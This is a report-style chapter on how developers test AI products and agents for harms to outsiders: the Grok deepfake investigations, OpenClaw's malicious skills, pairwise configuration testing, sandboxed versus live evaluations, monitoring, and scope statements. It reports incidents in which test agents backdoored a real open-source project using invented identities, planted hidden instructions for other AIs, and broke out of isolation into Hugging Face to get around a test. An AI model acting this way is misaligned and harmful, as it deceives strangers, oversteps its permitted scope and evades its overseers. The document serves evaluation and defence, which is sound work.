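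In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could type a short request to have Grok alter photos of real people. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, turn it into a sexualised image and circulate it on the same platform. With a separate image editor, the stranger would have had to save the photo, upload it, download the result and find somewhere to post it.

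The harm was large, though its exact size is uncertain. Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok at one point generated more than 6,000 sexual deepfakes an hour, according to Global News. Even a filter that stopped 99% of these would have let through about 60 an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, said more cautiously when it opened its investigation that the images of children "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

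In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner found that both companies had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI agreed to some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The finding covers the safeguards at launch, but it doesn't establish that nobody had tested the tool, because a company can test a product, find a problem and release it anyway.

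Regulators in Europe are asking more directly how X assessed the risk. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry under that act, the EU's law on online platforms, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions and had sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying them. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that in the UK, X must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service. By October, Ofcom had gathered evidence about X's assessment but had not issued even a provisional view. The EU inquiry was still open in early December.

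X's published risk reports are the main evidence so far about its assessment. Vergnolle writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X's 2026 report does acknowledge that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but the report mostly treats such images as made elsewhere and brought to X.

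If these readings are right, X's public assessments had a serious gap in scope. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system, and that platforms shouldn't be free to leave out whatever they like. But companies don't publish every internal test, so it's unclear from the reports what X or xAI tested before the launch. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That would have limited how much testing the team could do, though other staff may have done some.

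Outsiders can judge the attempted repairs more easily, because they can test the products without the companies' help. On 15 January 2026 X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

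A fix in one product also may not reach the others. Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok, and Ofcom has had to treat the standalone version separately because gaps in UK law kept it from investigating the creation of illegal images there. xAI restricted the standalone version after discussions with Ofcom, and later added further limits for UK users. Testing only the Grok account on X would not have shown whether those limits worked.

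Testing the integration would require some measurements beyond those used to test the image editor. Staff could post photographs of consenting adults on a private copy of the platform and have other test accounts ask Grok to undress them. They would record how many requests produced an image, how many images appeared in public posts, how many other accounts saw them, and how long they stayed up after a complaint. Running the same requests in the standalone chatbot would show whether X's version was easier to misuse. Testing for sexualized images of children needs a different method, since producing them would usually be a crime even in a test.

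American courts are now considering part of the question of who should have prevented the harm. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Neither court has ruled on these claims.

### OpenClaw, where users choose the permissions

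X decided what Grok could do on its platform, but no company does this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. People install it on their own computers, connect a model and decide which files, accounts and add-ons it can use. The model's developer doesn't set these permissions, and the volunteers who write the software don't know what each user has chosen.

Staufer and colleagues mention OpenClaw as one of the agents that have arguably raised concern about the technology to its highest level yet. One reason for concern is OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that malicious skills had made OpenClaw a way to deliver malware. A developer that had tested its model with only OpenClaw's basic software would have missed this, because the danger came from software that users added later.

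The developer has no shop or platform to give a set of tests to, so it has to build examples itself. Its staff could install OpenClaw on an isolated computer with the default settings, add some popular skills and a malicious one they wrote, and see what their model does. The results would apply only to the permissions the staff chose, and other users may grant far more. It would be hard for the developer to call such a widely known agent unforeseeable under the EU Code, even though it had no part in designing the agent.

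### Covering many configurations with a few tests

A developer can't test every product that its customers might build, but it can choose a small number of configurations that differ in useful ways. Suppose the cloud company's customers can turn each of ten settings on or off. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations, and testing them all at 60 runs each would take 61,440 runs.

Many failures need only one or two settings, so software testers often use *pairwise testing*. For any two settings, at least one configuration must have both on, one must have both off, and the other two patterns must each appear somewhere as well. Ten settings form 45 pairs, with four patterns each, which makes 180 patterns to cover. Six configurations are enough:

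| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own instructions | – | On | On | On | – | – |
| Filters removed | – | On | On | – | On | – |
| Web browsing | – | On | On | – | – | On |
| Outgoing email | – | On | – | On | On | – |
| Access to customer records | – | On | – | On | – | On |
| Memory between sessions | – | On | – | – | On | On |
| Public posting | – | – | On | On | On | – |
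| Refunds | – | – | On | On | – | On |
| Customers' uploads | – | – | On | – | On | On |
| No human approval | – | – | – | On | On | On |

Configuration 1 has everything off, so it covers the "both off" pattern for every pair. Each setting is on in three of the other five configurations, and no two settings have the same three. Two groups of three chosen from five must overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. Because the groups are different but the same size, each setting is also on in at least one configuration where the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so the method works for up to ten settings.

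Configurations 3 and 5 both combine customers' uploads with public posting, as X did with photographs and Grok, but only configuration 5 also removes human approval.

Kleitman and Spencer, and separately Katona, proved in 1973 that no smaller table works for ten settings. Five configurations can cover the pairs for at most four settings, while seven can cover them for 15. The practical case for pairwise testing comes from studies of ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the known failures in a set of medical devices, but only 76% of those in a web browser. Pairwise testing could easily miss a larger share of failures in AI products than in the browser, since their behaviour depends on language as well as settings.

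Ordinary software also tends to fail every time the same conditions occur, but a model may fail in one run and not the next. For example, the builder's own instructions and the lack of human approval occur together only in configuration 4. If this pair causes harm in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. By the rule of three, 60 runs would miss it only about 5% of the time. At 60 runs per configuration, the table takes 360 runs, and the tasks should vary for the same reasons as in any other test.

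When a configuration fails, the table doesn't show which settings caused the failure. Configurations 2 to 6 each have six settings on, which makes 15 possible pairs. To find out which settings matter, staff have to turn them off one at a time and do repeated runs after each change.

A more serious limit is that some harms need three settings on at once. An attacker repeating EchoLeak in a customer-service product might need customers' uploads to bring in the instruction, customer records to steal, and outgoing email to send them. Every pair of these settings appears in the table, but no configuration has all three on. The same is true of 30 of the 120 possible groups of three.

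The simplest remedy is a seventh configuration with every setting on. It includes every dangerous combination of enabled settings, but one setting may hide the effect of another. For example, an assistant that can browse might look up an answer instead of opening the customer records. Staff could instead use 12 configurations based on a design that Plackett and Burman published in 1946 for industrial experiments. These cover all eight on/off patterns for any three of the ten settings and take 720 runs, at 60 per configuration. The tests could still miss harms that depend on four settings.

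The settings are also simplifications. "Builder's own instructions" could mean anything from a polite greeting to an order to get money out of callers, and testing one set reveals little about the others. Staff should write several versions for the runs in each configuration, including at least one that a fraudster might use.

Pairwise testing also doesn't account for how many people use each configuration. If the cloud company can share this information, the developer should add the most common configurations to the table, along with any that combine payments or publishing with weak controls. Testing a random sample of customers' products is a poor substitute, because a sample of 60 has about a 55% chance of missing a configuration that 1% of customers use. If the cloud company has 10,000 customers, about 100 products use that configuration.

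## Running tests with live tools without harming outsiders

Most of the tests for the developer's agent need a browser and an email account. If staff connect these to the real internet, the agent will meet things that nobody thought to simulate, but it may also send a false payment request to a real office worker, which would make the test itself a channel of harm. If staff disconnect the agent, outsiders are much safer, but the test may miss what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do.

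In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real people or organisations.

### The institute's July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. Its staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice at the time.

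Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent real people harmful files and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

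The people the agent targeted had no connection to AISI. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent found them because names in the exercise happened to match names on the internet, and it kept trying for 34 hours. It wrongly expected their software to reach a machine inside the simulated network.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI doesn't present these figures as a comparison between the models, and The Hacker News notes that the two may not have faced the same conditions. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they weren't separate incidents.

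On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the response came three days after the behaviour began, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

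By then, outsiders had already dealt with the most serious problems. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. Two accounts controlled by the agent publicly disputed the student's warning, and he began to doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it accepts that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The student had also spent his own time on a test he had never agreed to join.

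### What the institute blamed and what it changed

AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed.

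Outside experts in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* disagreed about what mattered most. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the human decisions. In her view, people built agents to find ways into software and placed them in permissive or faulty environments, and the agents did what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators never authorised.

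Later evidence suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the set-up. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But a tester usually doesn't know in advance which kind of model they have, so Mitchell's point about human decisions is more useful when designing a test.

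AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. It had made all three changes by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and could then resume most of its evaluation work. It regards the changes as one phase of a longer effort. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI had also said it would check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

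### Two other ways for a test to reach outsiders

In tests involving the security firm Irregular, the agents had internet access by mistake. A commentary in SC Media describes an OpenAI test in which staff told the model it had no internet access, although it did. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked that site as if it were part of the exercise. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by other companies. At least two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until somebody told them. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in a single scenario, which it has fixed. If each of Anthropic's cases was a single run, a spot check of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding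 any of them.

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from an evaluation that was meant to be isolated. They found a previously unknown flaw in software between the test environment and the internet, then entered Hugging Face's live systems. They were apparently looking for information that would help them solve or get around the test, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. According to SC Media, Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion and found no changes to the models, data or public pages it hosts. A better check of the settings could have caught the fault at Irregular, but probably not this flaw, because nobody knew about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier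 models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

### Four kinds of test environment

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which testers run an agent's actions to limit the agent's access to anything outside. Testers can close it completely, simulate the internet inside it, open it to a few sites, or open it to the whole internet while somebody watches.

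| Environment | Channels it can reveal | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Misuse of local files and accounts, planted emails in a dummy mailbox, attacks inside a simulated network | Anything that needs a web search, an outside service or a stranger's reaction | Building the environment and checking that it is closed |
| Simulated internet | Errands across several sites, planted web pages, deception of invented people | The oddities and defences of real sites, and how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious | Much more building, and constant work to keep the imitation convincing |
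| List of permitted sites | Real integrations, such as another company's version of the model | Harm through any site that isn't on the list | Upkeep of the list, and some risk to other users of the listed sites |
| Monitored live access | Routes that nobody planned for, and the reactions of real services | Whatever would have followed an action that the monitor blocked | Continuous staff attention, with outsiders bearing any risk that remains |

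Tests run in full isolation can still be informative. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it ran all its tests on the well-defended network, published in December, with the internet off. The tests still showed what AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a rapid advance since April. But the network had no real users for an agent to deceive and none of the cloud login services that most companies rely on.

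Designing and building a realistic network probably accounted for most of the expense, since GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost only $429 and its successor's cost less than half that. Help Net Security reports that AISI had help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Simpler exercises are cheaper, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public hacking challenges lack realism and represent defenders' monitoring poorly.

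An agent in a closed environment can still learn about the outside world. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite precautions, an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is testing it may behave differently, so staff should check file names, account names and old logs for clues before they start.

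A simulated internet suits the tests for pathways 2 and 5, since staff can invent the company website, the workers and the planted page. Its main weakness is that it contains only what somebody thought to include. No designer would have added two unrelated software developers whose details resembled something in the exercise, and that coincidence led to the July attack. Simulations reproduced the behaviour afterwards, when researchers knew what to look for, so they are better for measuring a known problem than for discovering a new one.

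A list of permitted sites is a sensible compromise for pathway 8, because the testers need to reach only the cloud company's version of the model. But a list doesn't limit what an agent does on the permitted sites. The July agents had internet access partly to download tools, so any list would probably have included a code-sharing site, and the most serious attack took place on one. EchoLeak likewise sent its data out through an approved service. Copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand is safer. If that isn't possible, staff can allow downloads and block uploads, but an agent can still leak private data by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

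With monitored live access, much depends on how often the monitor misses something. Suppose it blocks 95% of harmful actions before they leave the system, and an agent attempts 19 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

A persistent agent can therefore get past a monitor that performs well in tests of single actions, just as a persistent attacker can eventually compromise a model that resists most planted emails.

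Diario TI recommends testing in stages. Testers start with simulated networks and invented targets, then allow approved destinations with decoy data. They permit access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval. This order also saves money. If the fraud team's agent sends false payment requests to a dummy mailbox, the staff know they have something to fix without running a more dangerous test.

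### Limits, monitoring and stopping

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes that testers relax a model's safeguards only inside a sandbox whose outer boundary stays in force whatever happens inside. In July, the sandbox AISI used protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the open connection left outsiders without similar protection. Lu also points out that some protections don't need to be as sophisticated as the agent. A rule that blocks the public internet works even if nobody understands what the agent is planning.

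The task instructions should still state the limits, because adding a sentence is easy. In simulations with GPT-6 Astra, one added sentence about scope prevented most of the violations. In the follow-up study of Mythos 5, an instruction not to attack worked far better than evidence that the target was real, so it seems better to give the agent a rule than to give it a fact and rely on it to draw the conclusion.

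A rule also works better when the environment is faulty. In the OpenAI test, the false statement that the model had no internet access may have made the real website look like part of the exercise. An instruction to stop and report if the model reached anything outside a list of targets would still have made sense. Staff can also choose invented names that can't belong to anyone, such as addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve for such uses. A model may recognise those as fake, so staff could instead register a plausible name and keep it registered.

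If staff want to test whether an agent will harm outsiders without being asked to, telling it not to changes the behaviour they are trying to measure. They should run that test in a simulation, where they can leave the instruction out.

Monitoring has to work faster than the agent. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents afterwards wouldn't be enough. AISI's one-hour response was quick by human standards, but an agent with an email account can send hundreds of messages in an hour. The software should therefore hold anything the agent tries to send outside the sandbox until somebody approves it. This slows tests and may be impractical for an agent that needs thousands of outside exchanges.

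Testers should decide before the test what will make them stop it. Lu would let an expected failure continue while it remains safely contained, because the agent's next actions may be informative. Testers should stop if the activity could affect real people or systems, if it goes beyond agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it properly. The fraud team, for example, could decide to stop if the agent tries to contact any address outside the test, even if the attempt fails.

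Stopping the agent may not stop tasks it scheduled, programs it started or work it handed to a second agent. Lu therefore wants a record of all such work and a separate check afterwards that it has ended. Effects outside the boundary are harder to handle, because a shutdown can't recall a message or undo a change to another organisation's system. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left on the site. Later agents can find such material until someone removes it.

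The records also have to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. An evaluator may discover months later that a network setting was wrong, and will then need to know which runs used it. SC Media suggests recording these details for every run:

- the version of the test environment and its actual network access;
- the list of targets;
- the model, and which safeguards were on;
- whether other customers' tests shared the environment;
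- the date, and where to find the stored evidence.

The network entry should be based on measurement, since the documents did not match the real connection in the OpenAI test. A developer that hires an outside tester should also have a contract that requires the tester to report any serious fault in an environment the developer's tests used, even if it was found during another customer's test, and that gives the developer the right to have its old runs checked for that fault. Good records make such checks feasible at scale. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

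### When not to test a channel live

Before connecting an agent to anything real, staff should assume that it will do the worst thing the connection allows, and ask who would be harmed. If that could be someone who hasn't agreed to take part, they should test the channel live only if they could stop the action before it reached that person or fully undo it afterwards. The model's good behaviour in earlier tests doesn't count as a way of stopping a harmful action. To check the other protections, staff can again replace the model with a script that tries every harmful action against dummy targets.

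Live tests also call for caution because a test large enough to detect a rare harm will probably cause it. By the rule of three, the developer needs 300 clean runs to claim that an agent harms outsiders in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true rate is exactly 1%, 300 live runs would harm outsiders three times on average, and the chance of at least one harmful run is about 95%.

The rule still allows most of the fraud tests in some form. The test for pathway 2 stays in the simulation because the agent must never send its messages to real office workers. For pathway 3, the agent can talk to paid volunteers who know they are in a fraud study, as long as the software can deliver messages only to them and no real money can move. The test for pathway 8 needs a live connection to the cloud company, but the finished messages go only to the fraud investigators.

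A drawback of this rule is that it would have prevented AISI from making its July discovery. Nobody had predicted the behaviour, and a closed test might have left it hidden until a customer's agent did something similar. Simulations won't remove this drawback entirely. But AISI had switched off filters that most customers can't, so its test probably put strangers at more risk than ordinary use of the same models would. If staff can find no safe way to test a channel, they can still use the other treatments, such as blocking it. For instance, an agent that writes to strangers could go on sale with a draft folder and no "send" button.

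## Reporting untested channels and reopening the scope

Anyone who sees only the results of the developer's five tests can't tell which channels the staff left out. A *scope statement* is a written record of which channels they tested, which they didn't, and why. It also needs an end date, because the agent will soon have new tools and customers.

### What a scope statement contains

A usable statement covers seven things:

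- *Configuration*: the exact model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards in each test, and the network access that staff measured in the test environment.
- *Channels considered*: every pathway on the list, including those nobody tested.
- *Treatment*: which of the five options the developer chose, from a direct test to accepting the risk.
- *Reason*: why the developer chose that treatment.
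- *Evidence*: the number of runs and attempts, and where to find the records. For a block, this is the check that the block works.
- *Acceptance*: who accepted the remaining risk. Tested and blocked channels need this too, since neither treatment removes all of it.
- *Lapse*: the date when the statement expires, and the changes that would end it sooner.

For the fraud example, the configuration part describes each of the four forms separately. The agent uses the current model and the developer's own scaffold, and has one email account, a browser, a calendar and memory between sessions. Staff tested it on a simulated internet with dummy mailboxes and confirmed that it had no outside connection. The statement dates from 1 February 2027 and expires on 1 August.

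Six of its twelve rows appear below. *The dates and all the results are invented*, and a real statement would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Pathway | Treatment | Reason | Evidence | Accepted by | Lapses early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Fraud presented as a routine errand | Tested | A bad result would delay the release | 38 of 200 tasks produced a convincing payment request, then 9 of 200 new tasks after repairs | Chief risk officer | The agent gets a new tool or a better scaffold |
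| 4. Planted email triggers false payment requests | Tested | A bad result would cost the agent its email account | An attack worked within ten attempts in 3 of 100 pairs | Chief risk officer | The model or the email tool changes |
| 6. Attachment plants a false note in memory | Blocked | Users would hardly miss the feature | A script that always tries to save text from attachments failed by all 12 routes | Head of engineering | The memory or attachment software changes |
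| 7. Messages obtained in innocent-looking pieces | Blocked for now | The test for pathway 8 doesn't cover it | None yet | Nobody | Staff finish a direct test |
| 9. Fake bank helpline | Monitored | The builder is the criminal and won't run a test | The cloud company found 4 of 5 dummy helplines within a day | Chief risk officer | The cloud company stops sharing its logs |
| 12. Agent reveals the director's travel | Accepted | The expected loss is about €5,000 a year, less than the cost of a test | Staff estimates only | Chief risk officer | The agent can read more calendars, or a customer reports a leak |

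Pathway 7 is in the table because the test for pathway 8 didn't give the result needed to cover pathway 7 as well. If the developer accepted pathway 7 anyway, five pathways would be neither tested nor blocked. Their combined risk would be about 2.5% a year, above the developer's 2% limit. The developer therefore keeps the programming interface closed until staff have tested pathway 7 directly.

The evidence column also shows that some entries have little support. With 3 successes in 100 pairs, the true rate for similar pairs could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The result for helplines, four of five, is even weaker evidence, since the true detection rate could be as low as 28%.

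### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many of the same elements, spread over a long document. OpenAI tested Astra's tool use in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must ask the user first, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 3.0% with the policy. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). Because OpenAI reports both configurations, a company that builds an agent without the policy can see which figures are closer to its product.

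OpenAI has retired two older sets of prompt injection tests, including the one for connectors, because recent models do too well on them. It now reports a harder outside test by Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retiring an easy test is sensible, but a scope statement should say which test now covers the channel, so that the channel isn't dropped from the evaluation along with the old test.

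The card also contains some good examples of disclosed limits. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning or a different scaffold could bring out more. It explains that it skipped the most demanding biology tests on a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. It also acknowledges that none of its tests of communication between agents measures whether one user's agents contact each other inside its coding product, Codex, although staff had noticed this happening.

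Other developers have been more informative on other points. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic gave prompt injection results for more surfaces than OpenAI did. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a rule about how long a result lasts. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing do too, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The paper recommends that, in addition to a timetable, developers state what observed behaviour would invalidate a safety case, because they are working to improve many of the same abilities between tests.

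*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found a similar mixture in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weaker on examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The elicitation conditions matter more here, because readers need them to know how hard the testers tried and with what tools.

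### The STREAM standard

For their comparison, Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The criteria fall into six groups:

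1. *Threat relevance*: the capability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question.
2. *Test construction*: the number of questions, how people or models graded them, and how far the graders agreed.
3. *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods testers used to get the most out of the model.
4. *Model performance*: typical and best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
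5. *Baseline*: how people performed, or why a human comparison wouldn't work.
6. *Interpretation*: the conclusion, what would prove it wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

One of Astra's biology tests shows why readers need to know about safeguards. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%. A report with only the first score would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

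STREAM states that it covers benchmarks, not red-teaming or experiments with people, and that it assesses only the reporting. A badly designed test can therefore earn full marks if the developer describes it fully. The summary checklist has no item for channels the developer left out, so a developer could satisfy STREAM for every test it ran and never mention that its agent can send email. A scope statement fills that gap, and STREAM supplies the detail for the evidence column.

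### Whether publishing gaps helps attackers

Criminals could use a list of untested channels to decide where to start. If the developer announces that the cloud version lacks filters, fraudsters will go there first, including some who wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report and give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party then confirms in the report that it has seen them. OpenAI does something similar. Its system card only summarizes an internal safeguards report that its safety advisers and leadership used when they approved the launch. OpenAI also kept its detailed biological attack scenarios private but showed them to selected outsiders.

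This reply is a convincing reason to withhold details such as a working bypass, the exact threshold of a filter, or the name of a reseller with weak controls, but a weaker reason to keep the whole list private. An attacker learns very little from reading that an email agent might be open to planted emails, since OWASP and MITRE already publish such techniques. Builders and customers benefit much more, because they can test the channel themselves or turn the feature off. They can't all be given access to a private list, since one of the cloud company's customers may be the fraudster behind the fake helpline.

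The developer should publish the kind of channel, how the evaluation handled it, and why, but restrict details that would save an attacker real work. Once staff have fixed a gap, they can usually publish those details too. Anyone given the restricted details to review must have enough time and independence to disagree with the developer. Saying that an institute received the documents gives much weaker assurance than saying it read them and found the omissions reasonable.

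### How outside evaluators' access narrows the scope

Many developers invite outsiders to test a model before release, but "independently tested" can refer to very different levels of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. The last column combines the paper's account of the limits with the kinds of channel in the fraud example.

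| Level | Access to the model | Information about its use | What evaluators may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Prompts and answers, the model's reasoning, versions trained not to refuse, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, tools and permissions | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, and hidden triggers for bad behaviour |
| 2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, the probabilities behind each word, and the filters' responses | Private settings for tools, data and applications | Abilities that only an inspection of the model's internal workings would reveal |
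| 3, white-box | The internal workings themselves, and direct access to the filters | Design of the scaffold, including how it filters outside content | Anything that depends on another company's product, data or customers |

The first two levels include at least 20 business days, the same minimum as in the EU Code, and the third includes more. In practice, evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning at full testing speed for only two of them.

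Short deadlines are especially bad for testing secondary channels. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffold or rerun tests that failed. They have to use what they already have, which is more likely to be a set of questions than a simulated office. Deeper access only partly makes up for a short deadline, because evaluators need time to use it. It also creates risks, such as leaks of trade secrets and of ways around safeguards, though Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers.

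The Astra evaluations also show how a report can disclose this narrowing. OpenAI includes Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI also discloses in the card that the AI Security Institute wanted to test whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks with tools, but couldn't complete those tests.

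A scope statement should put this information in the rows it affects. Suppose an outside firm tests the developer's chat product and programming interface for five days and finds nothing. That result belongs in the rows for pathways 1 and 7, while the rows for planted emails and memory should state that the firm had no access to the agent. The firm should also approve the wording, since the developer has an interest in making a five-day test sound thorough.

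Charnock and colleagues based their levels on public information and their reading of the EU Code, so the levels may miss access that companies give some evaluators without disclosing it. The levels are most useful as a common vocabulary. A report can list the model access, the information and the number of days separately, since a generous allowance of one doesn't imply a generous allowance of the others.

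### When to reopen the scope

Six kinds of event should make staff look at the statement again before its expiry date:

- *A new tool or permission.* If the agent can now make payments, staff need to look for new pathways as well as repeat old tests.
- *A new access route.* A reseller or a fine-tuning service may bypass safeguards that earlier results relied on.
- *A better scaffold.* If the agent used to lose track after 20 conversations, a new memory system may let it handle hundreds.
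- *A large integration.* A product with millions of users changes the number of victims, even if the failure rate stays the same.
- *An incident elsewhere.* Staff should ask whether the same sequence could happen in their system.
- *A flaw in the test environment.* Every result from that environment is in doubt until staff have checked it.

Staff don't have to repeat the whole evaluation each time. They can start with the rows whose last column matches the event, then check whether the event creates a pathway that isn't on the list.

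OpenAI reopened its assessment less than four weeks after releasing Astra. On 29 September 2026 it launched *dots*, always-on agents that use the same model but have their own cloud computer and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI added new tests for them in an appendix to the system card. In one, it sent each agent 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks. No attack succeeded in 100 runs. By the rule of three, this supports a claim that fewer than about 3% of such runs would end in a successful attack. The total of 16,600 attack emails doesn't support a much stronger claim, because the 166 in each run all went to the same agent.

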